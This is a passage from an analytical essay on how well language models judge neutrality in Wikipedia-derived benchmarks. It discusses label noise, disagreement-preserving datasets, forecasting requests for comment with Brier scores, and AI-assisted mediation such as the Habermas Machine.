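GPT-4 usually removed the words that the editor had removed, which is surprising given how badly it labelled sentences. This is partly because it changed so much. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence on average, not counting very common words, while editors added or removed fewer than 4. Deleting more words tends to raise recall, and a model that deleted every word would have perfect recall. The task was also easier than labelling in one respect, because the model didn't have to determine whether something was wrong with the sentence.

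Many of the extra changes had nothing to do with neutrality. In a sentence about a language in Java, the editor deleted only "Unfortunately", while GPT-4 also reworded much of the rest. In another sentence, GPT-4 dropped "noted" from a description of a photographer but added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". GPT-4 sometimes arguably did better than the editor, though. One article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which if anything is a stronger claim, and GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat".

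The researchers then showed 147 Americans recruited online ten pairs of rewrites each, without saying which rewrite was GPT-4's. Participants picked GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70 per cent of the time and as more fluent 61 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had been told to change as little as possible, so these rewrites lacked its most excessive edits. In a smaller pilot that let people call the two versions equally neutral, they did so in 21 per cent of cases but still chose GPT-4's version more often in the rest.

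### Newer models

The best score in a more recent test was only 69 per cent. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026) gave 400 sentences from the corpus to three of Anthropic's Claude models, using four increasingly detailed prompts. One was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and the other two came out in autumn 2025.

| Prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
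|---|---|---|---|
| "Biased or neutral" only | 58.0% | 63.0% | 51.75% |
| With a short version of the policy | 56.0% | 65.0% | 67.75% |
| With the policy explained | 56.5% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| With the policy explained and examples | 60.0% | 63.5% | 67.0% |

Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 51.75 per cent with the shortest prompt to 69 per cent with the policy explained, and the researchers conclude that it needs the policy to do well. But much of the rise may have a simpler cause, which is that every prompt except the shortest included an instruction to count even slight violations as biased. Sonnet called 22 of the 400 sentences biased with the shortest prompt and 197 with the policy explained, but the share of these verdicts that matched the editors' hardly changed (68 per cent before and 70 per cent after). The longer prompt made Sonnet flag more sentences, but it isn't clear how much of this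 was due to understanding Wikipedia's rule. Testing a prompt that contained only the instruction about slight violations would help to settle this.

The study also reports that Sonnet disagreed with the editors on 64 per cent of medical sentences, but that was only nine of 14. On the 81 political sentences, which matter more for disputes about values, it disagreed 27 per cent of the time, slightly less than average.

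Sonnet's 69 per cent is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 63 per cent because the two studies chose their neutral sentences differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues used editors' corrected versions of biased sentences, which often differed from the originals by only a word or two. Ahamed and colleagues used sentences that editors had left alone, which are probably easier to tell apart from biased ones.

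However, some of those untouched sentences may not be neutral, because an editor who fixes one sentence may not have read the next one closely. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikipedia's software, a 2024 analysis found promotional "peacock words" in 56 per cent of the edits in which newer volunteers added content to English Wikipedia. Other editors reverted only 22 per cent of the edits that contained them.

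No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 against editors' decisions about neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four newer models to judge articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by AI. All four rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often, but by very different margins. Claude rated 34.7 per cent of Wikipedia's articles neutral and 15.2 per cent of Grokipedia's, while Grok's ratings differed least between the two. This suggests that models still have different standards of neutrality, but the study had no editors' labels to show which model's standard was closest to Wikipedia's.

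### What a mismatch could mean

When a model disagrees with the corpus about whether a sentence is neutral, the model may have made a mistake, or the editor's label may be wrong. The editor may also have correctly applied Wikipedia's idea of neutrality while the model applied the general public's.

Some of the mismatches are plainly model error. GPT-4 misread the sentence about Obama, which is a mistake under any definition of neutrality. When ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium gave opposite answers about the same sentence, at least one of them had to be wrong by any single standard. These models also missed a pattern in the editors' decisions. Dadu, Pant and Mamidi (2020), in *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, trained much smaller models on nine-tenths of the corpus's pairs and tested them on the rest. Their best system got 71.6 per cent right, while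 GPT-4 later got 63 per cent on much the same task.

However, 71.6 per cent is not very good for a system with more than 300,000 examples to learn from. This could be because the system was weak, but it could also be because of *noisy labels*. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong and *a* the model's true accuracy. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, its measured accuracy will be

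*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term counts the cases where both the model and the label are right, and the second counts those where both are wrong and so agree. Pryzant and colleagues' hand check suggests that about 5.6 per cent of the "biased" labels are wrong, or 2.8 per cent of all labels in a balanced test. A measured accuracy of 69 per cent would then mean a true accuracy of about 70 per cent. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by randomly changing 5.6 per cent of the biased labels to neutral, and their mean accuracy barely changed.

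But that hand check counted only edits that had nothing to do with neutrality, and didn't test whether other editors would have agreed with the rest. Nobody has measured what share of the labels are wrong. If it were 20 per cent, a measured accuracy of 69 per cent would mean a true accuracy of about 82 per cent, and if it were 31 per cent, even a perfect model would score 69 per cent.

There are reasons to think it is well above 2.8 per cent. Each label comes from one editor on one day. When Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their own rewriting models didn't match the editor, they judged that in about 17 the model had made a different but equally valid correction. The labels can also depend on missing context. Johnson and colleagues point out that calling someone a dictator may be biased in one article and an accurate summary of the sources in another. Someone who sees only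 the sentence can't tell which, and the same is true of "a far-right political party".

The best evidence for *different standards* is that ordinary readers preferred GPT-4's rewrites. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors often complained that AI-written text broke the site's rules, including the neutrality rule. If the public likes what editors reject, a model can fail a test based on editors' decisions while doing what most of its users want. This is plausible because developers train chatbots partly on ratings from people who have never edited Wikipedia.

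The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The interviewees did not judge the same rewrites as the crowdworkers, and no panel of editors was shown the rewrites that the crowdworkers judged. The crowdworkers may also have mistaken fluent writing for neutral writing, since they found GPT-4's versions more fluent too. They were not experts at spotting bias, and the typical participant got two of the three practice questions right. In an earlier test by Pryzant and colleagues, crowdworkers identified the word that an editor had changed only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a trained model. The crowdworkers' lower score could reflect a lack of practice just as easily as a different idea of neutrality.

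Editors may also make only small changes for reasons unrelated to their standard of neutrality. Bayer and Bri suggest that they may edit one another's writing cautiously to stay on good terms. An editor who deletes one word from a colleague's sentence might privately prefer GPT-4's complete rewrite. Low precision would then partly reflect editors' tact, which is useful in a dispute but isn't what the test was meant to measure.

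A researcher could tell these explanations apart by showing experienced editors and ordinary readers the sentences on which a model and the corpus disagree, along with the articles they come from. Neither group would know which answer came from the model.

| Explanation | Experienced editors would mostly agree with | Readers would mostly agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The original label | The original label |
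| Wrong label | The model | The model |
| Different standards | The original label | The model |

I suspect all three are common. Model error probably explains most of the failures of the 2023 models, and wrong labels probably explain a growing share as models improve. The experienced editors might also split evenly on a sentence, in which case it has no right answer, and a corpus with one label per sentence can't represent that.

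### Labels that editors discuss first

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for building tests that preserve editors' disagreements. Wikipedia editors use it to label edits during their normal work. Each editor gives an individual label, which nobody else can change, and can mark it as uncertain. Each edit also has a shared "primary" label, which starts as the first editor's label. Anyone can change the primary label, and editors who disagree are encouraged to discuss it on a talk page. The tool never sets it by majority vote, because Wikipedia doesn't decide disputes that way.

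Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. They judged whether each edit damaged the article and whether its author had acted in good faith, which are usually easier questions than whether it was neutral. Even so, editors who felt sure of their answers sometimes disagreed. One edit had split a link in two, which some thought broke a style guideline and others thought made the text easier to read. The researchers treat confident disagreement like this as a likely difference of opinion, and disagreement between unsure editors as a sign that the case is ambiguous. This distinction would be very useful in a dataset about values, because more information might help the unsure editors, but the confident ones may want different things.

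Discussion also seems to improve the shared labels. The researchers took 90 edits that individual editors had labelled alone under an older system and had the Wikibench group label them again. The two sets of labels differed on 33. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing either set, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older ones. If the 90 edits were typical, a single editor's label is an unreliable answer key even for a question as simple as whether an edit did damage.

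The choice of labels can also change which model scores higher. Kuo and colleagues compared two systems that Wikipedia uses to find damaging edits. ORES was trained on editors' explicit judgements, while its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, was trained on which edits other people had reverted. Revert-Risk's developers had tested both on past reverts and found that Revert-Risk did better in almost all scenarios. On Wikibench's labels, ORES did better, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.79. This is partly because ORES was trained to answer the same question as the Wikibench editors. But Revert-Risk also wrongly flagged an edit that removed vandalism. The edit was reverted, as the model had predicted, because the vandal kept undoing the repair.

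Wikibench also has weaknesses as a model for a neutrality test. Only 57 per cent of the edits had labels from at least two editors, so many of the "shared" labels were one person's opinion. The twelve participants were volunteers who mostly patrolled Wikipedia for bad edits every day, and the researchers asked them for at least ten labels and three discussions a day. Judging due weight would take editors far longer, because they would have to read the sources. The Wikimedia Foundation has started on a more modest test of Tone Check, its tool for detecting non-neutral wording. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable volunteer evaluation of Tone Check model in additional languages* sets out a plan for at least three volunteers in each of ten languages to check at least 30 examples each, to see how often they agree with the model.

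Discussing the labels can also lead editors to change the rule being tested. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how editors of the Dutch Wikipedia helped build a model that rates article quality. Three editors labelled each article in a sample of about 100, and they disagreed on 56. When they discussed why, they found that some had been applying a requirement for sources very strictly. They decided that the requirement was in the wrong place on the quality scale and rewrote the scale, so some of the old labels no longer matched it.

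## Testing models on disputes with no agreed answer

The Dutch editors could settle their disagreements by rewriting the quality scale, but many disputes about values are never settled. Researchers can't score a model on these disputes by comparing its answer with an agreed one, so they have chosen several other criteria.

### Four targets

Suppose someone asks a model whether the party in the invented dispute is far-right. Testers could check whether the model's answer mentions that people disagree, describes the sides fairly, or stays consistent when the question is reworded. They could also ask the model to predict what the fourteen editors will decide.

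A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model that answers "Some of the party's supporters deny it, but every serious scholar uses the term" mentions the dispute but misdescribes it, because the five editors who opposed the label accepted that the sources use it and objected only to stating it as fact. A model that answers "yes, it is far-right" however the question is phrased is consistent but doesn't mention the dispute. A model could also forecast "no consensus" just because it has learned that nine against five often ends that way, without being able to describe what either side wants.

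### Noticing that people disagree

On some tests, models usually acknowledge that a question is debatable. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality, from two existing datasets and the web. They put 1,000 of these to twelve models without any hint that the questions were debatable, and a separate model judged whether each answer acknowledged the debate. GPT-4o did so 95 per cent of the time, and the lowest-scoring model, the small Phi-3 mini, did so 72 per cent of the time.

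These scores have two problems. The judging models matched human verdicts at most about 80 per cent of the time, so small differences between the top scores mean little. More importantly, every question in the set is debatable, so a model that began every answer with "people disagree about this" would get full marks, even though it would also say this about the shape of the Earth. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could use their measure to build models that present settled facts as open debates. The obvious remedy is to add questions with settled answers and penalise models that call them debatable.

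Models are much worse at acknowledging a dispute when the question doesn't sound controversial. Fane and Surdeanu's *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged the disputes. Letting the models reason at length before answering hurt more than it helped.

Wikidata stores facts as short statements, and editors can attach notes called qualifiers to them. One example in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) names Constantine of Preslav as the creator of the Cyrillic script, with a qualifier marking this as a hypothesis. A qualifier can also mark a statement as "disputed", which makes disputes easy to find, but Wikidata sometimes gives only one answer to a contested question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which used Wikidata to test models' memory, found this in politically contested entries for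 Cape Plaka in Crimea and Loaita Cay in the South China Sea.

These cases are closer to normative disputes than they look. Two people can agree on which army controls Crimea and which governments recognise the annexation, and still disagree about whose territory it is, because they disagree about what makes a claim to territory legitimate. But "which country is Cape Plaka in?" sounds like a quiz question, and a model that has learned to answer quiz questions will probably name one country. Almost any model would treat "Is the annexation of Crimea legitimate?" as a disputed question. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two studies, though they also used different models and different standards.

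Models may sometimes fail to mention a dispute because they cannot recall both accounts. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources conflict, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They gave the questions to 32 models, including several from mid-2026, with no access to sources. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52 per cent of the questions and only one for another 45 per cent. Models gave both accounts more often when the less common one appeared in more of the documents the researchers searched.

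Reasoning helped here. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fane and Surdeanu's findings, because extra reasoning could help a model recall a second date but also lead it to settle on one answer about a border. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. It matters for disputes about values because a developer might assume that longer reasoning makes a model more even-handed.

### Setting out the sides

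A model that detects a dispute may still describe it badly. Xu and colleagues wanted to measure how well answers cover the different views. They had GPT-4 read three to five documents on each question, mostly from government, university and non-profit websites, and write a short essay for each point of view it found. Three people checked the essays, and the researchers removed 767 that at least two of the checkers considered substandard.

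They then showed a small language model the answer they were grading, asked it to restate that answer, and calculated the probability it assigned to each essay as the restatement. This probability is higher when the answer already contains the essay's main points. In a check on 500 answers, this measure ranked answers much as people did, with a correlation of 0.83.

GPT-4o had the highest coverage of the twelve models and the tiny Qwen2 0.5B had the lowest, but GPT-4o's answers averaged 434 tokens and Qwen2 0.5B's averaged 72. The models rank in almost the same order by answer length as by coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This doesn't make the measure worthless, because longer answers have room for more views, but a developer who used it as a reward would probably get a model that writes needlessly long answers.

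A high coverage score also doesn't show that an answer is fair. Two of the three reference essays on the birth-order question argue that birth order has little or no effect on personality, so an answer that makes this point well gets credit for it twice. The measure also doesn't account for due weight, so a model could give a fringe theory four paragraphs and the mainstream view one, and still score well for including both.

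Models have scored lower on other tests of coverage. Poole-Dayan et al. (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, found that models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means covering every viewpoint. DeepSeek V3 scored highest. Their automated version of the test ranked models much as human participants did, with a correlation of 0.88.

Coverage also depends on whether the user has revealed a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's real answers to a question into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer of the claims when the user had revealed a belief. This is a serious weakness for handling disputes, since people in an argument nearly always reveal what they think. A test with only neutral questions would miss it.

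### Consistency across wordings and roles

VAL-Bench tests whether a model keeps the same stance on a controversial issue when the prompt is framed differently. It contains 115,000 pairs of prompts about issues taken from Wikipedia. In each pair, one prompt invites the model to support a position and the other invites it to oppose the same position. Another model then judges whether the two answers express the same stance. The stance can be neutral or definite, as long as the model keeps to it.

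Consistency rates ranged from about 10 to about 80 per cent, and only Anthropic's Claude models reached the top of that range. Among models that reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 per cent, GPT-5 scored 26 and o4-mini scored 12. However, a model can avoid contradicting itself by not taking a position, and about 24 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's responses contained no real information, compared with under 1 per cent of GPT-5's.

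A low score isn't always a fault, either. A model trained only to predict text almost always supplied whatever reasoning the prompt called for, and it got the lowest score among the models without a reasoning mode. A student preparing for both sides of a debate would want this. But suppose the brother and sister arguing about a relative's new name consult the same model. He asks why people should respect the new name, and she asks why it is reasonable to keep using the old one. Each comes away with a persuasive essay and the impression that the model agrees, which probably makes their argument worse.

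GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models at acknowledging debate on DebateQA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tenth. On VAL-Bench, however, OpenAI's models generally scored far below Claude models. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks mostly tested different versions of these companies' models, but it suggests that noticing a dispute and answering consistently are separate skills.

Changing a model's role can matter even more than rewording the question. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions in ten sets, including moral dilemmas, social customs and political controversies. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70 per cent of people chose the same answer. They gave the questions to five models in four ways:

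- The model answered directly and could call the matter debatable.
- It read a short case for each side, compared them and could declare a tie.
- It gave each case a separate score out of ten, with equal scores counting as neutral.
- Two copies of the model debated the question over three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

Models were usually neutral when they answered directly. When they compared two cases on controversial questions, the share of neutral results fell by 79 to 96 percentage points, depending on the model. In debates it fell by 35 to 75 points. The drop was smaller for moral dilemmas, at 34 to 69 points when models compared two cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more neutral about moral dilemmas when it scored each case separately.

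How often debates ended in a tie depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, between 8 and 11 per cent of debates were ties, whichever model did the debating. With the small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, between 62 and 65 per cent were. If the arguments strongly affected the rate of ties, stronger debaters should have changed it more.

This is a problem for some of the training methods discussed earlier. If a developer uses one model to judge arguments while training another, the judge's preferences could pass to the trained model, even if that model looks neutral when asked directly.

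The drop in neutrality overstates the bias, though. The models comparing the essays had to assess how helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed each one was, and one of two essays is usually better written. Someone can prefer an essay against the death penalty because it is better written, without opposing the death penalty. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that the models considered reasoning and presentation, and often declared a tie when both essays were well argued. They also saw signs of real preferences, such as a tendency to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence. A cleaner test would have each model judge several pairs of essays on the same question, varying which side has the better essay.

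Models may also be less neutral than their direct answers suggest. In a preliminary test with open-ended answers, GPT-4o often picked a side, and models were more likely to stay neutral when the prompt offered neutrality as an option. The researchers also accept that neutrality is sometimes the wrong response. People disagree about whether alcohol should be legal, but a model deployed in a country that bans it may need to take a definite position.

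### Where the questions come from

None of these tests uses Wikipedia's discussions. VAL-Bench draws on what Wikipedia's articles report about controversies, and Fane and Surdeanu use structured data. DebateQA and *Arbiters of Ambivalence* take their questions from other datasets and the web. All four give the model competing positions but leave out the weeks of argument between the people who hold them.

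Some older tests get a little closer to the disputes. *WikiContradict* (2024) has 253 cases in which two Wikipedia passages contradict each other, found through tags that editors had left on the articles. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) uses the edit histories of controversial articles to find cases in which one editor replaced a word and the next edit restored it, and treats the two words as competing answers to a question. It excludes pairs involving an anonymous editor to avoid vandalism. This method captures what the editors disagreed about but not why, and it works only for disputes over a word or so, such as whether to write "a herb" or "an herb". It could catch someone deleting "far-right" from an article about a political party, but not a dispute over how much of the article to spend on the party's critics.

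Tests built on Wikipedia's discussions have mostly rewarded models for forecasting outcomes or recognising what editors were doing. In *WiDe-analysis* (2024), for example, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke had models predict the results of deletion debates. The forecasting tests have also been easy to pass by counting editors' recommendations. Tests that reward something closer to fairness have used other material, so the fourth premise is weakly supported.

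### A harder forecasting test

A better test could use requests for comment. They cover a much wider range of questions than deletion debates, and many end without consensus. The model would read the question, the discussion and the article as it stood when the request opened, then give a probability to each of three outcomes: editors adopt the proposal, reject it, or reach no consensus.

To hide the votes, the researcher would first have to delete the bolded "support" and "oppose", any running totals, the closing statement and every comment that mentions the result. The researcher should also replace the editors' names with numbers, since a model's training data may include a prominent editor's past votes.

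Even then, the remaining text would reveal many positions. In Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's tests on deletion debates, a fairly small model identified the position taken in individual comments with 94 per cent accuracy. A researcher could check how well the positions are hidden by running a similar model on the edited discussion and seeing whether a simple count of its guesses still predicts the outcome.

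If it does, a second version of the test could list each distinct argument once, however many editors made it. In the far-right dispute, nine people's comments might reduce to two arguments and five people's to one. The model would then have to judge which arguments the closer found strong, because it could no longer count editors. This version leaves out the number of supporters, which closers can legitimately give a little weight, and whoever writes the list could bias it. But comparing a model's scores on the two versions would show how much it relied on the count.

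### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model may also know how an old dispute ended. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes questions settled before a model's training data end, which the model may remember, from those settled afterwards, which it has to work out. Wikipedia is an extreme case because even a model that never saw the discussion can learn the outcome from the article's wording. A model asked how the 2024 "Gaza genocide" discussion ended hardly needs to read the arguments to answer.

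The test should therefore use only disputes that closed after the model's training data end, preferably several months after. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that the cutoff date a developer announces doesn't guarantee that the model has no later information, since the effective date can vary between topics and sources. It isn't a problem if the training data include earlier rounds of the same dispute, such as a 2023 argument over the party's label, because many of the editors in the new discussion also know how those rounds went.

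Letting the model search the web would spoil the test, even with a date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions whose answers were already known. Later information got through so often that it substantially inflated forecasting scores. For a Wikipedia dispute, the current article alone could reveal the outcome. Any sources the model may read should be copies saved before the dispute closed.

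The choice of disputes can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which the researcher could verify every possible answer by the time of the test. If a researcher in early December collects only the October requests that have already closed, many of the bitter ones will be missing because they are still waiting for a closer. The sample will then contain too few cases of "no consensus", and a model could score well by never predicting that outcome. It would be better to list every request that opens in October, wait until the spring, and report separately how many still have no formal result.

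This limits the size of the test. Between 2011 and 2017, closers wrote formal statements for about 580 requests a year. At that rate, a model whose training data ended six months ago would have fewer than 300 to forecast, and only some of those would be disputes about values. The test would also need new disputes for each new generation of models.

### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is a standard way to score forecasts of this kind. It adds up, over all possible outcomes, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0, for complete certainty about what happened, to 2, for complete certainty about something that didn't.

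In the far-right dispute, the closer found no consensus for the proposed sentence. Suppose one model had given probabilities of 0.70 for adoption, 0.20 for rejection and 0.10 for no consensus. Its score is

0.70² + 0.20² + (0.10 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34.

A more cautious model that had given 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50 gets

0.35² + 0.15² + (0.50 − 1)² = 0.1225 + 0.0225 + 0.25 = 0.395.

Lower scores are better, so the cautious model does much better than the confident one. The confident model scores worse than a model that uses no information about the dispute and assigns each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

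| Forecast (adopt, reject, no consensus) | Score if no consensus | Score if adopted | Score if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.695 | 1.095 |
| One third each | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

One dispute proves very little. If a different closer had adopted the proposal, the confident model would have won. Over many disputes, though, the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If outcome *i* really happens with probability *q_i* and the model's forecast is *p_i*, its average score will be

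Σ(*p_i* − *q_i*)² + Σ*q_i*(1 − *q_i*).

The model controls only the first sum, which is smallest when its forecasts equal the true probabilities. The second sum comes from uncertainty about the outcome that no forecaster can remove. Suppose the true probabilities for disputes like this one are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50. The cautious model would average a score of 0.605, the best possible, and the confident model would average 0.89. About two dozen such disputes would usually be enough to tell these two models apart, but it could take hundreds to distinguish two good models.

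The formula also shows why it matters to count "no consensus" as an outcome. If the researcher dropped those disputes, as many studies of deletion debates have done, the confident model would look better than it is, because its score would never drop for predicting a winner when there was none.

Some models may be particularly bad at predicting stalemates. One way to forecast a discussion is to have copies of a model play the participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tried this with 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each simulated participant a real participant's initial answer. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on the definition. In two comparisons designed to make the scoring fairer, the simulated groups reached it about 34 percentage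 points more often than the human groups, and about 44 points more often when the models reasoned before replying. The simulated groups' consensus was also a poor guide to whether they had the right answer.

A logic puzzle has a correct solution that can persuade people, so the result may not apply exactly to a dispute over a political label. Still, fourteen simulated editors would probably agree on the first sentence of the party's article much sooner than fourteen real ones. About a fifth of the people in Shao's groups never posted, while the simulated participants almost always did.

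Models' scores would need to be compared with other forecasts. One would use only how often each outcome occurred in earlier requests. Another would come from a simple program that counts the hidden votes, to show how well vote counts alone predict outcomes. Experienced closers could also forecast outcomes from the same edited discussions. If they did no better than the forecast based on past frequencies, the outcomes would depend on the hidden information, and a model's poor score would be little evidence of how well it understood the arguments.

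### Forecasting and judgement

A model that beat all of these would have learned a lot about how Wikipedia makes decisions. Editors could use it to tell when a badly worded request was heading for a stalemate, but it might still judge the disputes themselves poorly.

The naming of Chelsea Manning shows the difference between predicting how editors will settle a dispute and judging how they should. An ideal forecaster would have predicted in August 2013 that the article would go back to "Bradley Manning", and in October that it would move to "Chelsea Manning". Both forecasts would have been right, and neither would have required an opinion on whether people should be able to choose their own names. A thoughtful person who believed in August that the article should use "Chelsea" would have forecast wrongly if they had assumed editors would agree.

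A model can also forecast well by learning things that have nothing to do with the merits. As in the dispute over the Gaza title, it will forecast better if it discounts comments that don't mention policy, even one that makes an important moral point. If experienced editors tend to get their way, recognising how they write will also help, and a perfect forecaster would predict even the closers' mistakes.

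In the far-right dispute, the cautious model scored well because it gave 0.50 to "no consensus". It could have done so without identifying the attributed sentence that both sides would accept, which was the most useful thing anyone found in the discussion. The researcher could also ask the model to name any wording that most participants on both sides would accept, and compare its answer with the closing statement. This would come closer to testing judgement, but it would work only where the closer had recorded such an agreement.

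## Models as mediators, closers and parties to a dispute

A mediator looks for a sentence that both sides of a dispute would accept, and a closer reports that they accept it. The fifth premise was that skills learned from Wikipedia's disputes transfer beyond an encyclopedia. How plausible this is depends partly on which of these jobs the model would do.

### Three roles

A *mediator* helps the parties agree. Mediation succeeds if both sides still accept the result months later and nobody misled them or wore them down.

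A closer states what the participants decided. A closing statement is good if people on both sides recognise their own arguments in it and other closers would mostly agree with it, even if the losing side doesn't like it.

A *party* argues for one view. Parties are supposed to take sides, so the standard is whether they argue fairly. People who share the view should recognise it as their own, opponents should find their position described accurately, and the party should drop any point that turns out to be wrong.

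These jobs need different habits. A mediator has to suggest new wording at times to be much help, but a closer oversteps by imposing wording that nobody proposed.

| Role | Sign of success | Records on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Both sides accept the result, and still do later | 237 mediations that volunteers closed as successes |
| Closer | Both sides recognise the summary, and other closers agree with it | 4,086 formal closures of requests for comment, plus the results of about 400,000 deletion discussions |
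| Party | Allies and opponents both find the argument fair | About 250,000 comments in requests for comment alone |

The last figure is an estimate based on the 7,316 requests in Im's data, which drew an average of 34 comments each. These comments show how people argue but not who argued fairly, and only a few thousand talk-page comments have WikiTactics' detailed labels.

Successful mediations are much scarcer than formal closures of requests for comment. De Kock and Vlachos found 237 on the dispute resolution noticeboard, about one for every 17 closures. The true number must be higher, because editors also mediate informally on talk pages, where nobody labels the result. If 5 per cent of the 7,425 unescalated disputes in WikiDisputes included an outsider's proposal that both sides accepted, they would add about 370 examples, but someone would have to read the discussions to find the actual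 share.

### The missing comparison

Even a large collection of successful mediations would not show what would have happened if the mediators had acted differently. Suppose a volunteer suggests attributing a disputed label to named sources, and the parties agree. The record doesn't show whether they would have agreed if the volunteer had suggested something else or stayed out of it. If *Y*(1) is the outcome with the suggestion and *Y*(0) the outcome without it, the effect of the suggestion is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and each record contains only one of these outcomes.

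Collecting more records doesn't solve this, because volunteers choose what to suggest and when. Here are 200 invented disputes:

| | Mild disputes | Bitter disputes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer suggested attribution | 64 of 80 agreed | 6 of 20 agreed | 70 of 100 agreed |
| Volunteer did not | 16 of 20 agreed | 24 of 80 agreed | 40 of 100 agreed |

Suggesting attribution made no difference to whether a dispute ended in agreement. Mild disputes did so 80 per cent of the time and bitter ones 30 per cent of the time, with or without the suggestion. But volunteers made the suggestion more often in mild disputes, so the rate of agreement was 30 percentage points higher where they made it. A model trained on these records would learn to recommend attribution everywhere. A researcher who could measure bitterness could correct for it, but volunteers also respond to things that are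 hard to measure, such as a hint that one editor is looking for a way out.

In a randomized trial, chance would decide which disputes got the suggestion, so both groups would have about the same mix of mild and bitter disputes. The researchers could also ask the parties months later whether they still accepted the result, which the archive rarely shows.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Of the noticeboard cases that ended in either success or failure, 61 per cent were successes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 71 per cent, a trial would need about 350 disputes in each group, or 700 in total. De Kock and Vlachos found only 386 cases with either outcome in the noticeboard's archives.

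Closers mostly avoid this problem because a closing statement doesn't change the discussion it describes, so researchers can compare statements that several closers write about the same discussion.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers can get the missing comparisons by asking the same people to judge several proposals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used this approach to build the Habermas Machine. The system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works as follows:

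1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election to choose which drafts to show.
5. The people rank those statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
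6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The people rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to each other directly.

The reward model was trained on the rankings that people gave in earlier rounds. Each ranking compares several answers to the same disagreement, which Wikipedia's archive lacks. This data seems to have been valuable. In a follow-up analysis, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the small, dated reward model outperformed a much larger general-purpose model that lacked this training.

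But the simulated election can favour majorities. Suppose again that all fourteen editors in the invented dispute rank the attributed sentence second, behind their own side's wording. "Far-right" beats each alternative by nine votes to five, so it wins under the Schulze method, the ranked-choice count that the system uses. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine also tried a rule that considers only the least satisfied person. That rule would choose the attributed sentence if both sides found it acceptable.

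The critiques seem to counteract some of this. When a group's members disagreed with each other, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. The researchers measured where each text stood between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

### What the trials found

The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to act as a human mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for its greater length.

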